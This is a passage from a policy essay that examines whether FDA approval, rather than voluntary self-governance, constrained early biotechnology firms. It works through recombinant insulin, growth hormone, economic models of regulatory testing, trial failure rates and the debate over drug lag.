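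There is little evidence on whether the voluntary rules prevented harm. NIH risk assessments concluded that recombinant organisms were extremely unlikely to infect people. Containment may have mattered more for the few experiments with dangerous organisms, but there is no good record of how companies handled those.

Premise 2, that self-governance did not bind the companies and mostly concerned laboratory research, is therefore broadly right. The exceptions are the places that made the Guidelines law and the advice on large-scale production that the NIH added in 1980. Defenders of self-governance can fairly say that companies followed most of the rules even though no federal agency could make them do so, but it is much harder to show that this prevented serious harm.

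## How FDA approval governed the first biotechnology products

A company could ignore the NIH Guidelines without breaking federal law, but it could not sell a new medicine without the FDA's permission. Premise 3 is that this requirement covered most of what the early companies wanted to sell. Human insulin is a good test of this premise because it was the first medicine made with recombinant DNA to go on sale, and Lilly had to deal with both the NIH and the FDA to make it.

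Many diabetics inject insulin, a hormone that controls blood sugar. Eli Lilly had made it since the 1920s from the pancreases of pigs and cattle. The supply of pancreases depended on how much meat people ate, and it fell sharply in the United States between 1970 and 1975, while the number of patients using insulin grew by about 5 or 6 percent a year. Lilly feared a shortage and hired Genentech, a new company, to work on making human insulin in bacteria. Irving Johnson writes in *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* that their success was announced on 6 September 1978.

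### Making insulin in bacteria

Insulin consists of two protein chains. Lilly grew them in separate batches of *E. coli* and joined them afterwards. Junod (2007), the FDA's historian, describes this as a safety precaution, since a bacterium that escaped and settled in someone's gut could make only half of the hormone. Safety may not have been the only reason, since Genentech had also purified the chains before joining them in its original laboratory work. Lilly was soon also using bacteria to make proinsulin, the single chain from which the body makes insulin. This promised a more efficient process.

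The bacteria needed such specific nutrients that they could not have survived outside the laboratory. That precaution came from Asilomar, not the FDA. Lilly also respected the NIH's 10-litre limit, which much of the industry had resisted. In June 1979 the company asked the RAC for an exception, and in October the NIH allowed it to use 150-litre containers. Lilly received permission for 2,000 litres in 1980, after RAC representatives and NIH officials visited the plant. By 1983 it was routinely using 10,000-gallon tanks.

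This is some of the best evidence for self-governance, because Lilly waited for permission even though the rule was expensive to follow. But Lilly also knew it would soon need the FDA's approval for the same product, which may be partly why it waited.

The FDA was mainly concerned with the purity of the finished drug. Junod lists bacterial proteins and DNA as possible contaminants, along with phages, viruses that infect bacteria and could get into the tanks. Lilly developed strict purification methods, monitored the tanks for phages and stopped any batch contaminated with them.

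To find out how much bacterial protein survived purification, Lilly ran a "blank" fermentation. It grew the production strain with the insulin code deleted and purified the result in the usual way, so anything left over had to be contamination. Small amounts of protein fragments remained, but they provoked an immune response only when mixed with a powerful immune stimulant. Patients who had taken the new insulin for more than a year showed no change in their antibodies to *E. coli* proteins.

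Lilly used 12 different tests to show that its product was human insulin. One was a form of chromatography, which separates substances finely enough to distinguish human insulin from pork insulin, which differs by a single amino acid. In another, Lilly cut the insulin at known points with an enzyme and checked that only the expected pieces appeared. Lilly also injected the insulin into rabbits to see how it affected their blood sugar. Irving Johnson writes that chromatography had come to be considered a more precise measure of potency than the rabbit test, but that most regulators still emphasised the rabbit test. Regulators' preferences therefore probably influenced which tests Lilly ran, sometimes for the worse.

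Lilly had to remove a great deal of unwanted material from the older product, animal insulin, too. Slaughterhouses did not control bacterial contamination of the glands they collected, and the cells that make insulin are less than 1 percent of a pancreas.

### The trials and the application

Lilly needed an IND in effect before it could test the insulin on people in the United States. According to the National Academies, an IND covers animal results, trial plans, the drug's structure, the manufacturing process, the consent forms and the investigators' backgrounds. But the FDA did not control the first injections of recombinant insulin into people, because the first trials began in the United Kingdom in July 1980. Trials in West Germany and Greece followed within weeks, and the American trials came last.

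In one double-blind study, 121 of 243 patients switched from animal insulin to the new product after a month of observation. Their diabetes control worsened slightly in the first month but returned to "good" or "very good" over the next two months. After three months, they needed about the same daily dose as before.

The study was good evidence that the insulin worked, but it was too small and too short to rule out harms that were rare or slow to appear. A side effect that affected one patient in 100 would have had about a 30 percent chance of appearing in none of the 121 patients. Henry Miller, the FDA's medical reviewer for the product, recalls that Lilly's trials covered thousands of diabetics in all, which would have made a side effect that common hard to miss.

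Lilly filed its NDA on 14 May 1982, and the FDA approved the insulin on 28 October, 167 days later.

The FDA required a full application for every recombinant drug, even though it accepted a shorter one for many conventional drugs whose active ingredient was identical to an approved drug or a natural substance. Lilly's insulin was identical to the insulin in the human body, but it still needed a full application because a new process could introduce new impurities. Junod adds that officials were also responding to public fears about the technology. The reviewers expected to relax the requirement once they knew that recombinant products carried no special risks.

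The FDA decided that its existing review procedures were good enough for genetically engineered drugs. As Miller explains in the Genetic Literacy Project's *Quick FDA approval of GMO human insulin 36 years ago*, the agency already had long experience with insulins and with drugs made by microbes.

### Why the review took less than six months

This was very fast compared with the average approval time for new drugs, which Miller puts at 30.5 months. In *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation*, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, gives an average of slightly less than three years for 1980.

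The approval nearly took longer. Miller's team was ready to recommend it after four months, but Miller's supervisor refused, fearing that people would accuse the FDA of rushing if anything went wrong. A month later, while the supervisor was on vacation, Miller took the file to the division director, who signed it.

Approval took only five months, but the requirement still constrained Lilly because most of the work came before the application. By then the trials had been running for nearly two years. The FDA had held a conference on recombinant insulin and growth hormone in mid-1980, and its scientists had worked with Lilly's on production problems in the company's plants. Lilly had also sold insulin for decades and knew what regulators would want. *Pharmaceuticals*, another chapter of the Office's 1984 study, says that Lilly met the FDA's requirements in "record time", by which it means four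 years from the first bacterial insulin. Lilly could not sell the product to Americans during those four years.

The FDA's five-month review of Lilly's insulin was too short to reveal harms that take years to develop. FDA scientists who had helped to solve Lilly's production problems may also have found it harder to judge the results sceptically. Neither Junod nor Miller describes a defect that the FDA caught and Lilly had missed. The insulin case shows that Lilly had to follow the FDA's rules, but not that those rules prevented an injury.

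Miller, now a critic of much biotechnology regulation, tells the story to show that officials delay good products to protect themselves. The supervisor's reaction supports his point. But an official who expects to be blamed for a bad drug also has a strong reason to look for problems, and a company's own safety committee may not have that reason.

At first, the new insulin was not much better for patients than animal insulin. *Pharmaceuticals* reports that some people had substantial allergic reactions when they first took it, which disappointed those who had hoped that human insulin would not cause them. Miller remembers no systematic problems, and the two accounts could both be right if the reactions were occasional. The FDA can approve a drug that is safe and effective even if it is no better than the one it replaces. According to Junod, recombinant insulin has since proved safe in millions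 of patients and has almost completely replaced animal insulin.

### Growth hormone and the danger of the older product

Children who lack growth hormone can take it as a medicine. In the early 1980s, all the supply came from the pituitary glands of human corpses. In early 1985, the FDA received three reports of young people who had taken the hormone and developed Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease that is almost unknown in children. The hormone was contaminated with prions, the misfolded proteins that cause the disease.

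The FDA had the hormone withdrawn from the American market in May 1985 and sped up its approval of a recombinant version, which could not carry the disease because it did not come from human tissue. France kept using the older hormone longer. Junod counts 74 cases there, 33 in the United States and 35 in Britain, and concludes that the FDA's quick action clearly prevented many more. The action probably saved lives, but these figures are weak evidence of how many. They are not adjusted for the number of children treated in each country, and some batches of hormone may have been more contaminated than others.

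This episode complicates the case for the FDA. Genetic engineering made the medicine safer by replacing a dangerous raw material. The FDA's most valuable act was removing a product already on sale, after doctors had reported deaths. Any delay before then in approving the recombinant hormone would have left more children taking the dangerous one.

### Biologics and diagnostic tests

The FDA regulated hormones, including insulin and growth hormone, as drugs rather than biologics. The Office of Technology Assessment calls the distinction largely historical and bureaucratic, but it affected which approvals a company needed. A company making a biologic needed one licence for the product and another for the factory. For many biologics, the FDA also had to approve each lot before the company could release it.

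The biologics office had a reputation for flexibility and often relied on informal guidelines. By 1984 it had published three for biotechnology, covering the production and testing of interferon (a protein that helps regulate the body's response to viruses and cancer), antibodies used as treatments, and antibody test kits for blood banks.

Monoclonal antibodies bind to one specific target, which makes them useful for detecting a hormone or a virus in a sample. The FDA approved the first diagnostic product containing them in 1981, according to *Industrial Applications of New Biochemical Technology*, the agency's guide for its inspectors. That was a year before insulin, so the first product of the new biotechnology to pass the FDA was a test. Most other antibody test kits took a much easier route.

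Makers of these kits generally used 510(k) clearance, giving the FDA 90 days' notice and comparing each kit with one sold before May 1976. The older kits used mixtures of antibodies. Monoclonal antibodies were different and generally better, but the FDA accepted them as equivalent because they gave the same or better results for the same purpose.

Lilly had to file a full application for insulin identical to the natural molecule, while the makers of test kits could use a shortcut for antibodies that differed from the old ones. This makes some sense, because patients inject insulin, whereas a test kit only touches a sample. A wrong result can still hurt someone, but only if a doctor or patient acts on it. Kits for blood banks, where a missed infection could reach many patients, stayed with the stricter biologics office. The novelty of the technology did not determine how much evidence a company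 needed for either insulin or test kits.

### How much of the industry this covered

The Office's *Summary* of its 1984 study describes pharmaceuticals as the sector most active in commercialising biotechnology. It lists six kinds of medical product that companies were pursuing, which can be sorted by the rules of the time:

| Kind of product | Main route to market |
|---|---|
| Hormones such as insulin | Full drug approval |
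| Antibiotics | Full drug approval |
| Interferon | Biologics licence |
| Human serum albumin, a blood protein | Biologics licence |
| Vaccines | Biologics licence |
| Monoclonal antibody tests | Mostly 510(k) clearance |

By this rough count, five of the six kinds of product faced a full review. But the count gives a single vaccine project the same weight as dozens of test kits. Kits also reached the market faster, so they would have made up a larger share of early sales than of long-term plans.

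Companies were also working on crops, animal products, industrial chemicals, pollution control and electronics. The *Summary* says that many new biotechnology firms found animal agriculture attractive, partly because it was less stringently regulated. Even there, companies could not always avoid the FDA. The maker of an interferon for cattle tried to satisfy both the FDA and the Department of Agriculture because each claimed authority over the product.

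Companies also could not easily avoid FDA approval by selling abroad, because American law prohibited them from exporting unapproved drugs, apart from some shipments for clinical trials. Several large drug companies built factories in other countries partly for this reason, but most of the new firms could not afford to.

Premise 3 is therefore right about medicines, the main goal of the most active part of the industry. It is only partly right about diagnostic tests and does not apply to most other sectors.

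### How approval affects a company before the FDA decides

The FDA's influence over a drug company begins years before it rules on an application, partly because the company has to prove that its drug is safe and effective, and missing evidence counts against it. By contrast, if the FDA had suspected that a new variety of engineered corn was harmful, the agency would generally have had to prove that the corn was "ordinarily injurious to health" to remove it from the market.

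Because of the IND, the FDA also knows which American trials a company has run and sees the results at roughly the same time as the company, according to Carpenter and Ezell. This makes it difficult to run five trials and report only the best one, whereas a company testing a product voluntarily can keep a bad result to itself.

Approval also covers the manufacturing process, so the company needs the FDA's agreement to make significant changes to it. Lilly built plants in Indianapolis and Liverpool specifically for human insulin. A company that has invested in such a factory can lose a lot of money if the FDA refuses approval or delays it for long, so it has a strong incentive to find problems before the FDA does.

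The FDA approves a drug for the uses on its label and reviews the label's wording. Doctors can prescribe an approved drug for other purposes, but a company that wants to advertise another use has to provide evidence for it, which gives the company a reason to study the uses it expects to profit from.

Finally, Carpenter and Ezell note that a good reputation with the FDA can make a company's next approval more likely and faster. Reputation also mattered for products developed by start-ups, because the company applying for approval was often an established one with decades of past and future business before the FDA. Genentech, for example, left the manufacturing, marketing and regulatory approval of insulin to Lilly and collected royalties, and many other new firms made similar deals.

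### A model of why companies test more

Carpenter and Ting (2007) model this argument mathematically in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*. A firm has a product of unknown quality, *x*. If the product goes on sale, the firm gains *x* and the regulator gains *x* − *k*, where *k* measures how much more cautious the regulator is than the firm. Otherwise, both get nothing. The firm can run up to two tests, each of which costs it *c* and produces a public result, either success or failure.

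The firm starts with an expected quality of *m*/*n*, as though the product had already passed *m* out of *n* tests. Another success raises this to (*m* + 1)/(*n* + 1), and a failure lowers it to *m*/(*n* + 1).

For example, suppose that *m* is 4, *n* is 10, *k* is 0.41 and each test costs 0.005. For simplicity, suppose also that applying for approval is free and the regulator knows everything the firm knows. The product's expected quality is 0.40. Without a regulator, the firm sells it immediately, because quality in this model is never negative and no test result could change the firm's decision.

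The regulator would refuse the product at an expected quality of 0.40, because that is below the approval threshold of 0.41. So the firm runs a test, which has a 40 percent chance of success. Success raises expected quality to 5/11, or about 0.45, and the regulator approves. Failure lowers it to about 0.36, and the firm tests again. The second test has a 36 percent chance of success, and success would raise expected quality to 5/12, or about 0.42, just enough for approval. If the second test also fails, the firm gives up.

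| | No approval needed | Approval needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of tests | 0 | 1.6 |
| Chance that the product goes on sale | 100% | 62% |
| Average expected quality if sold | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Firm's expected gain, after testing costs | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The firm tests more because the regulator's threshold is higher than its own and the regulator can refuse approval. If the regulator could only recommend tests, the firm would go back to selling immediately. Real companies have other reasons to test, such as avoiding lawsuits and protecting their reputation with doctors, and Lilly would surely have done some testing of its insulin without the FDA. The example shows only why requiring approval leads a company to test more than it otherwise would.

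In the full model, the regulator does not know how promising the firm thinks its product is. A firm starting from 3 successes out of 10 might pass one test and apply, hoping to look like a firm that started from 4. The regulator can discourage this by sometimes refusing products that have passed only one test, but then it will refuse some good products and still approve some bad ones.

The model also predicts that after a short period of testing, mistaken approvals are more likely for firms that can test cheaply, usually the largest and oldest, while after long testing they are more likely for smaller firms. Carpenter and Ting found support in FDA records for the more surprising prediction, that under some conditions larger firms' products are less likely to be mistaken approvals. A quick application from a large, trusted company like Lilly is closer to the short-testing case, where the model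 implies a need for more caution, even though the insulin turned out well.

Of the 16,723 drugs in their data that had reached human testing and had reliable records, companies submitted only 2,789 to the FDA, or about one in six. Some of the rest were still in development, and companies would have dropped many of the others even without a regulator because they did not work or would not sell. But a count of the FDA's refusals would clearly miss most of the drugs that were eliminated.

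### When a higher standard backfires

A stricter regulator can also make a company give up sooner. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study a company that gains the same amount from approval whether its drug is good or bad. The company pays for research, and everyone uses the results to update *q*, the probability that the drug is good. The regulator gains *G* from approving a good drug and loses *L* from approving a bad one. If the regulator had to decide immediately, it would approve whenever *qG* was at least (1 − *q*)*L*. If *L* were four times *G*, the drug would need at least an 80 percent chance of being good.

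If the company can apply only once, and the regulator must accept or refuse immediately, the company stops its research as soon as *q* reaches 80 percent. If the regulator can keep asking for more evidence, it will require a higher *q*, since it benefits from the research without paying for it. Because the company must then reach a higher threshold, it abandons drugs with discouraging results earlier.

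In a hypothetical group of 100 drugs, half are good, so each starts with a 50 percent chance of being good. If the regulator approves a drug when that chance reaches 80 percent, and companies give up when it falls to 10 percent, about 11 bad drugs will go on sale and about 4 good ones will be lost. If the regulator raises its standard to 90 percent and companies respond by giving up at 20 percent, about 4 bad drugs will go on sale, but about 11 good ones will be lost. The points at which companies give up are invented for this example, but the trade-off is general.

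A regulator can reduce the problem by committing in advance to a fixed standard, somewhat lower than the one it would otherwise require. Companies then persist longer with drugs that might turn out to be good, and both sides do better. Henry and Ottaviani compare this to the FDA after 1962, when it gained authority to set standards for each stage of testing.

The model also implies that when research is costly enough, society does best if the company decides when to stop testing and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it request for approval. This is a serious argument against demanding ever more evidence, but a weaker one for self-governance, because even in this version of the model someone other than the company sees all the results and can refuse the product.

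## What clinical trials and slow product cycles prevented, and what they cost

FDA approval slows a new medicine in three ways that people often lump together. The FDA can stop a company from starting a trial or selling a drug. The company has to expose people to the drug in stages, first a few volunteers and then hundreds of patients, before it reaches the public. The process also takes time, during which harms that develop slowly can appear and news can arrive from other countries.

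A country can require approval before a drug is sold without requiring companies to test it on patients in stages. Frances Kelsey's refusal to approve thalidomide kept it off the American market, but the law at the time put few limits on testing. The company gave more than two million tablets to over a thousand doctors as an "investigational" drug, and about 20,000 patients took them. The FDA later counted 17 affected births in the United States. The 1962 reforms tightened the rules for both trials and approval.

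The distinction matters for self-governance because a company can stage its own releases and wait as long as it likes without any law, but the veto requires a government.

### Trial phases and failure rates

A company files an investigational new drug application (IND) before a drug's first American clinical trial, and the FDA has 30 days to object. The FDA's *Step 3*, a guide to clinical research, describes such objections as rare. Phase 1 trials then look for side effects and a tolerable dose, usually in healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials look for side effects and signs of benefit in patients, and Phase 3 trials test whether the drug works.

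*Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) examined how often drugs get through clinical trials, using data on more than 21,000 compounds. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) did the same with nearly 11,000 more recent development programmes, counting a drug once for each disease it was meant to treat.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | FDA decision |
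|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the trial | 20 to 100 | Up to several hundred | 300 to 3,000 | |
| Typical length, 2005–2015 (Wong and colleagues) | 1.6 years | 2.9 years | 3.8 years | |
| Share that move on, 2000–2015 (Wong and colleagues) | 66% | 49% | 59% | |
| Share that move on, 2014–2023 (Chancellor) | 47% | 28% | 55% | 92% |

The older success rates are higher partly because Wong and colleagues assumed that a drug had passed a phase if it later entered the next one, even without a record of the earlier trial. Chancellor reports that companies also drop weak drugs sooner, because they now look for early signs of benefit in Phase 1, which used to be mainly a safety test.

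On Chancellor's figures, about 47 of every 100 programmes survive Phase 1, 13 survive Phase 2 and 7 survive Phase 3. The FDA then approves nearly all of those 7, so fewer than one of the roughly 93 failures happens at its final decision. The FDA's veto may still cause many of the earlier failures, as in Carpenter and Ting's model.

Most drugs that fail in late-stage trials fail for reasons other than safety. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* (Hwang et al., 2016) followed 640 drugs that had reached the large trials meant to support approval. Of these, 344 failed, 57 percent of them for lack of benefit, 22 percent for commercial reasons and 17 percent for safety. Safety problems therefore stopped about 9 percent of the 640 drugs. *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) reviews earlier work with similar results, including a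 study that attributed 24 percent of Phase 2 and 3 failures from 2013 to 2015 to safety.

Trials therefore protect patients mostly from drugs that don't work. This matters because a useless drug still has side effects and may replace a treatment that works. But people who credit the FDA with keeping biotechnology safe usually have a different benefit in mind.

The whole process has not become faster. IQVIA, which runs trials for drug companies, puts the median length of clinical development at 10 years in 2025 in *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026). The figure was 8.9 years in 2024, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), which also reports that enrolling patients in a trial now takes 16.3 months. The gaps between trials grew by three months in 2025, according to the IQVIA Institute's *Global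 R&D Trends 2026* (2026). Researchers learn little about a drug's safety while waiting for the next trial to start.

Companies have not become much better at choosing drugs. Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026), in *Need for NAMs*, found that about 90 percent of drugs entering human trials failed in the 1960s, 80 percent in the 1980s and 91 percent in the 2010s. There are early signs of improvement at small companies using AI. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75 percent of these companies' AI-enabled programmes recently passed Phase 1, though the sample was small and industry-wide success rates did not change.

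### What a trial of a given size can rule out

Staged exposure works because a small trial can rule out common harms before many people are at risk. If a drug harms a proportion *p* of the people who take it, the chance that none of *n* trial participants is harmed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if nobody in the trial is harmed, we can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of harm is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

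| People who took the drug, none harmed | True rate is probably below | Harm at that rate among a million users |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 in 10 | 100,000 people |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 people |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 people |

Each trial stage makes the next one safer. A drug that poisons half of the people who take it would hurt about 15 people in a trial of 30, and the company would never give it to 3,000. A harm that affects one person in 100 has a 26 percent chance of appearing among the first 30 people and a 95 percent chance among 300.

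Vaccine trials usually include at least 3,000 people because developers are expected to be able to detect harms that affect one person in 1,000, according to *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, an essay by a physician who has worked on clinical trials. A harm that affects one person in 10,000 will probably still go unnoticed until the vaccine is on sale.

The rule also assumes that doctors will recognise the harm when it happens. This is easy if the harm is a strange new illness but hard if it is a heart attack, which some patients would have had anyway. If 1 percent of untreated patients have a heart attack during a trial and the drug raises this to 1.5 percent, researchers would expect about 22 heart attacks among 1,500 people taking the drug and 15 among 1,500 taking a placebo. Chance could easily produce such a gap, yet the drug would cause 5,000 extra heart attacks among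 a million users.

Finally, a trial can detect only the harms that appear while it is running, in the kinds of people who take part.

### TGN1412, Jesse Gelsinger and natalizumab

In March 2006, eight healthy men in London joined the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody meant to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. British regulators, not the FDA, had authorised it. Six of the men received the antibody, at 1/500 of a dose that monkeys had tolerated, and two received a placebo. Within 90 minutes all six had a severe immune reaction, and within a day their organs were failing. All six survived after intensive care.

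The regulators could have vetoed the trial, but they saw the animal results and let it go ahead. Researchers later found that certain immune cells in monkeys lack the molecule that the antibody binds to, so the animal tests could not have revealed the danger. Animal tests may often miss such dangers. Filipova and colleagues cite an estimate that these tests identify only 19 percent of serious side effects in humans, although several of them work for organisations that promote or sell alternatives to animal testing.

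Staged exposure limited the harm in the London trial to six people, while Elixir Sulfanilamide, which nobody had tested, killed more than 100. Staff in London gave the doses about ten minutes apart. If they had watched the first man for a few hours before dosing the next, they would have spared the other five. A British expert group later recommended leaving time between volunteers in the first trials of risky new drugs.

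Jesse Gelsinger was 18 when he joined a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. He had a mild form of an inherited liver disease, which he controlled with diet and medication, and he volunteered to help researchers develop a treatment for babies with the severe form. On 13 September, doctors injected him with a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the affected gene. He died four days later from a massive immune reaction.

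The FDA had allowed the trial to proceed, and the NIH's RAC had reviewed it. The researchers had raised the dose gradually over 17 earlier volunteers. But only one of them had received the same dose as Gelsinger, and one person staying healthy is weak evidence that a dose is safe.

The FDA then found that the researchers had broken the trial's rules. They had treated Gelsinger even though his blood ammonia level was too high, and they had not promptly reported serious side effects in earlier volunteers. The consent form did not mention that monkeys had died after higher doses of a similar treatment. The lead scientist had founded a company that stood to profit from the work. The FDA could have stopped the trial earlier, but it depended on the researchers to report problems.

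Natalizumab, an antibody for multiple sclerosis, went on sale before anyone recognised its most serious danger. The FDA approved it in November 2004, based on the first year of results from two-year trials. In February 2005 the manufacturers suspended sales after two trial participants who had taken the drug for more than two years developed PML, a rare and often fatal brain infection.

Doctors then re-examined the case of a man who had died in 2003 after taking natalizumab for Crohn's disease. They had thought he had a brain tumour, but he had died of PML. So when the FDA approved the drug, it had already killed someone in a trial without anyone realising.

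Yousry and colleagues (2006) reviewed 3,116 people who had taken natalizumab in trials and found three cases of PML, or about one in 1,000. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 people could miss a harm that occurs at about this rate.

Natalizumab worked well, and many patients wanted it back. The FDA allowed sales to resume in June 2006, provided everyone taking it joined a monitoring programme. Doctors later learned that the risk of PML is very low for people who have never been infected with the virus that causes it, and more than 1 in 100 for some long-term users who have. They could then keep prescribing the drug while steering the patients in most danger away from it.

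AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that the FDA is much less powerful and successful once a product is on sale. AI Now is a research organisation that favours stronger regulation of the technology industry. Natalizumab is a partial exception, since sales stopped within days after the manufacturers learned about the infections. But the FDA had a strong bargaining position, because the manufacturers needed its agreement to resume sales.

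### Whether delay adds safety by itself

Natalizumab seems to support slower approval, because if the FDA had waited about three more months, the infections would have come to light before the drug went on sale. The wait would have helped only because the trials were still running. A larger trial lasting one year might well have missed the infections, because the risk rises sharply after the second year of treatment.

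Waiting for review, unlike running a trial, does not by itself produce evidence about a drug. Lilly's insulin turned out to be safe despite its quick review. If the application had waited another two years, reviewers would have learned little more about the drug unless Lilly had kept studying patients. Insulin was an easy case, though, because doctors had decades of experience with similar products.

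Delay can also let a regulator learn from a drug's effects in other countries, but only if they use it first. Kelsey kept asking thalidomide's manufacturer for more data, and while the company was responding, doctors in Germany and Australia connected the drug to birth defects. American children benefited from evidence that came from harm to children elsewhere.

A 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees, hire more reviewers and set deadlines for its decisions. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that the faster reviews saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. If these estimates are even roughly right, the change was clearly worthwhile. But Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. Hiring more reviewers may be a safer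 way to save time than rushing existing ones.

Companies can also save time by providing less evidence. For example, a cancer trial may measure whether tumours shrink instead of waiting to see whether patients live longer. The AI Now Institute reports that 60 percent of new drugs in 2019 used at least one of the FDA's faster routes, some of which allow substitute measures like this. It found limited evidence that these routes bring patients much extra benefit, and some concern that they make drugs less safe.

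### Drug lag and Peltzman's study

After the 1962 reforms, useful medicines often reached Europeans years before they reached Americans. William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist, popularised the term "drug lag" for this delay. He compared the new drugs introduced in the United States and Britain between 1962 and 1971 and found that nearly four times as many were available only in Britain as only in the United States.

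The reforms may have prevented some drugs from ever existing. The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure this loss in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). American companies had introduced about 42 new drugs a year in the decade or so before the reforms, but only about 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman used the size of the drug market to predict how many would have appeared otherwise, and attributed the whole shortfall to the reforms. He also found little sign that they had kept many ineffective drugs off the market. He concluded that the reforms cost patients about as much as a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

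Critics pointed out that the number of new drugs had started to fall before 1962. Companies may already have found many of the easier drugs, and thalidomide would probably have made them more careful whatever Congress did. A raw count also treats a minor variation on an old drug as equal to a breakthrough.

Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) addressed some of these problems by comparing the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. During the 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States but only about threefold in Britain. This suggests that regulation did reduce innovation, but that Peltzman attributed too much of the decline to it.

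The original drug lag has since reversed. Downing and colleagues (2012) found that the FDA was first to approve 64 percent of the new drugs approved in both the US and Europe between 2001 and 2010. But Americans still wait for the trials, which account for most of the time and money spent developing a drug. Filipova and colleagues estimate that a successful drug takes more than 13 years to develop on average and costs up to $6 billion, about three quarters of which comes from failures. Other estimates are much lower: *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies* gives a range from under $1 billion to over $2 billion. Companies would pay some of these costs even without the FDA, since they would still want to know which drugs work.

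### Beta blockers and the invisible graveyard

Critics of the FDA argue that it is too cautious because nobody notices the people who die waiting for a drug. *Why Government Is the Problem (and What to Do about It)*, a polemic from the mid-1990s, describes two mistakes a regulator can make. If an official approves a harmful drug, the victims appear on television and Congress holds hearings. If the official delays a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had, and their families rarely know that a treatment might have saved them. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* calls these patients an "invisible graveyard".

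The essay's main example is beta blockers, which slow the heart and lower blood pressure. It says that the FDA approved the first of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after Europeans could use it, and that related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. The essay names no source for the death toll, but Louis Lasagna, a prominent pharmacologist, estimated that a seven-year delay in approving beta blockers for heart patients killed as many as 119,000 Americans, or 17,000 a year.

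That estimate of 17,000 lives a year is probably much too high. In an American trial of heart attack survivors that ended in 1981, 9.8 percent of patients on a placebo died within about two years, compared with 7.2 percent of those on propranolol. At that rate, doctors would have had to start about 650,000 extra patients on the drug every year to save 17,000. That is probably close to the number of Americans who survived a heart attack each year, and some of them could not have taken beta blockers safely.

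The estimate also depends on when doctors could have known that the drugs worked. A 1975 trial of the beta blocker practolol had promising results, but the drug turned out to damage some patients' eyes and abdominal organs, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use. Convincing trials of other beta blockers appeared only in 1981, and the FDA approved one of them, timolol, for heart attack survivors that year. Propranolol, another beta blocker, had been on the American market all along, so doctors could already prescribe it to these patients.

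Even a tenth of Lasagna's figure would still be about 12,000 deaths, far more than Elixir Sulfanilamide caused. In a broader comparison, Dale Gieringer (1985) estimated that FDA delays caused between 21,000 and 120,000 deaths a decade, while the agency's extra caution prevented at most about 10,000. But Gieringer measured the benefits against other countries that also regulated drugs, so his comparison suggests that the FDA was too strict and is little help in predicting what would happen if drugs needed no approval.

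### Whether the FDA asks for too much evidence

The right standard of evidence depends on how bad it is to approve a useless drug and how bad it is to reject a good one. The FDA usually expects a trial result so good that a useless drug would have at most a 2.5 percent chance of producing it. With a looser threshold, the FDA would approve more useless drugs but reject fewer good ones.

Suppose half of all drugs are effective, and a trial is large enough to give an effective drug a 90 percent chance of passing the usual threshold. Let *A* be the harm from approving an ineffective drug and *M* the harm from missing an effective one. The regulator wants to minimise the expected harm, ½α*A* + ½β*M*, where α is the chance that an ineffective drug passes and β is the chance that an effective drug fails. The best cutoff for the trial's test score is *d*/2 + ln(*A*/*M*)/*d*, where *d* is the average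 score of an effective drug, here about 3.24.

| Which mistake is worse | Best threshold (α) | Good drugs missed (β) |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a good drug is five times as bad | 13% | 1.7% |
| Both are equally bad | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| Approving a useless drug is three times as bad | 2.5% | 10% |
| Approving a useless drug is five times as bad | 1.7% | 13% |

In this example, the usual threshold makes sense only if approving a useless drug is about three times as bad as rejecting a good one. That may be reasonable for a mild condition that already has good treatments, but it seems wrong for a disease that will soon kill the patient.

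Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, did a more detailed version of this calculation for 25 of the deadliest diseases, using data on how much death and disability each one causes. They found that the FDA's usual threshold is too strict for some diseases and too loose for others. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few good treatments, the best threshold was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, about ten times looser than the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, slightly stricter than the usual one.

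The FDA already adjusts its standards to some extent. The AI Now Institute notes that the agency can approve a drug for a rare disease after a small trial. Announcing a much looser threshold would also be risky, because companies would respond by submitting weaker drugs. If only a tenth of the drugs in the example worked, instead of half, a threshold of 25 percent would let through more than two useless drugs for every good one.

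### The knowledge that approval produces

The invisible graveyard argument depends on knowing which delayed drugs were good, and often we know this only because someone ran the trials. The AI Now Institute cites law professor Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out.

Companies have little reason to produce this knowledge on their own. A company that tests its drug pays the whole cost but shares the benefit of a good result with rivals that sell similar drugs. If the result is bad, the company loses sales, so it may do better by leaving doctors uncertain.

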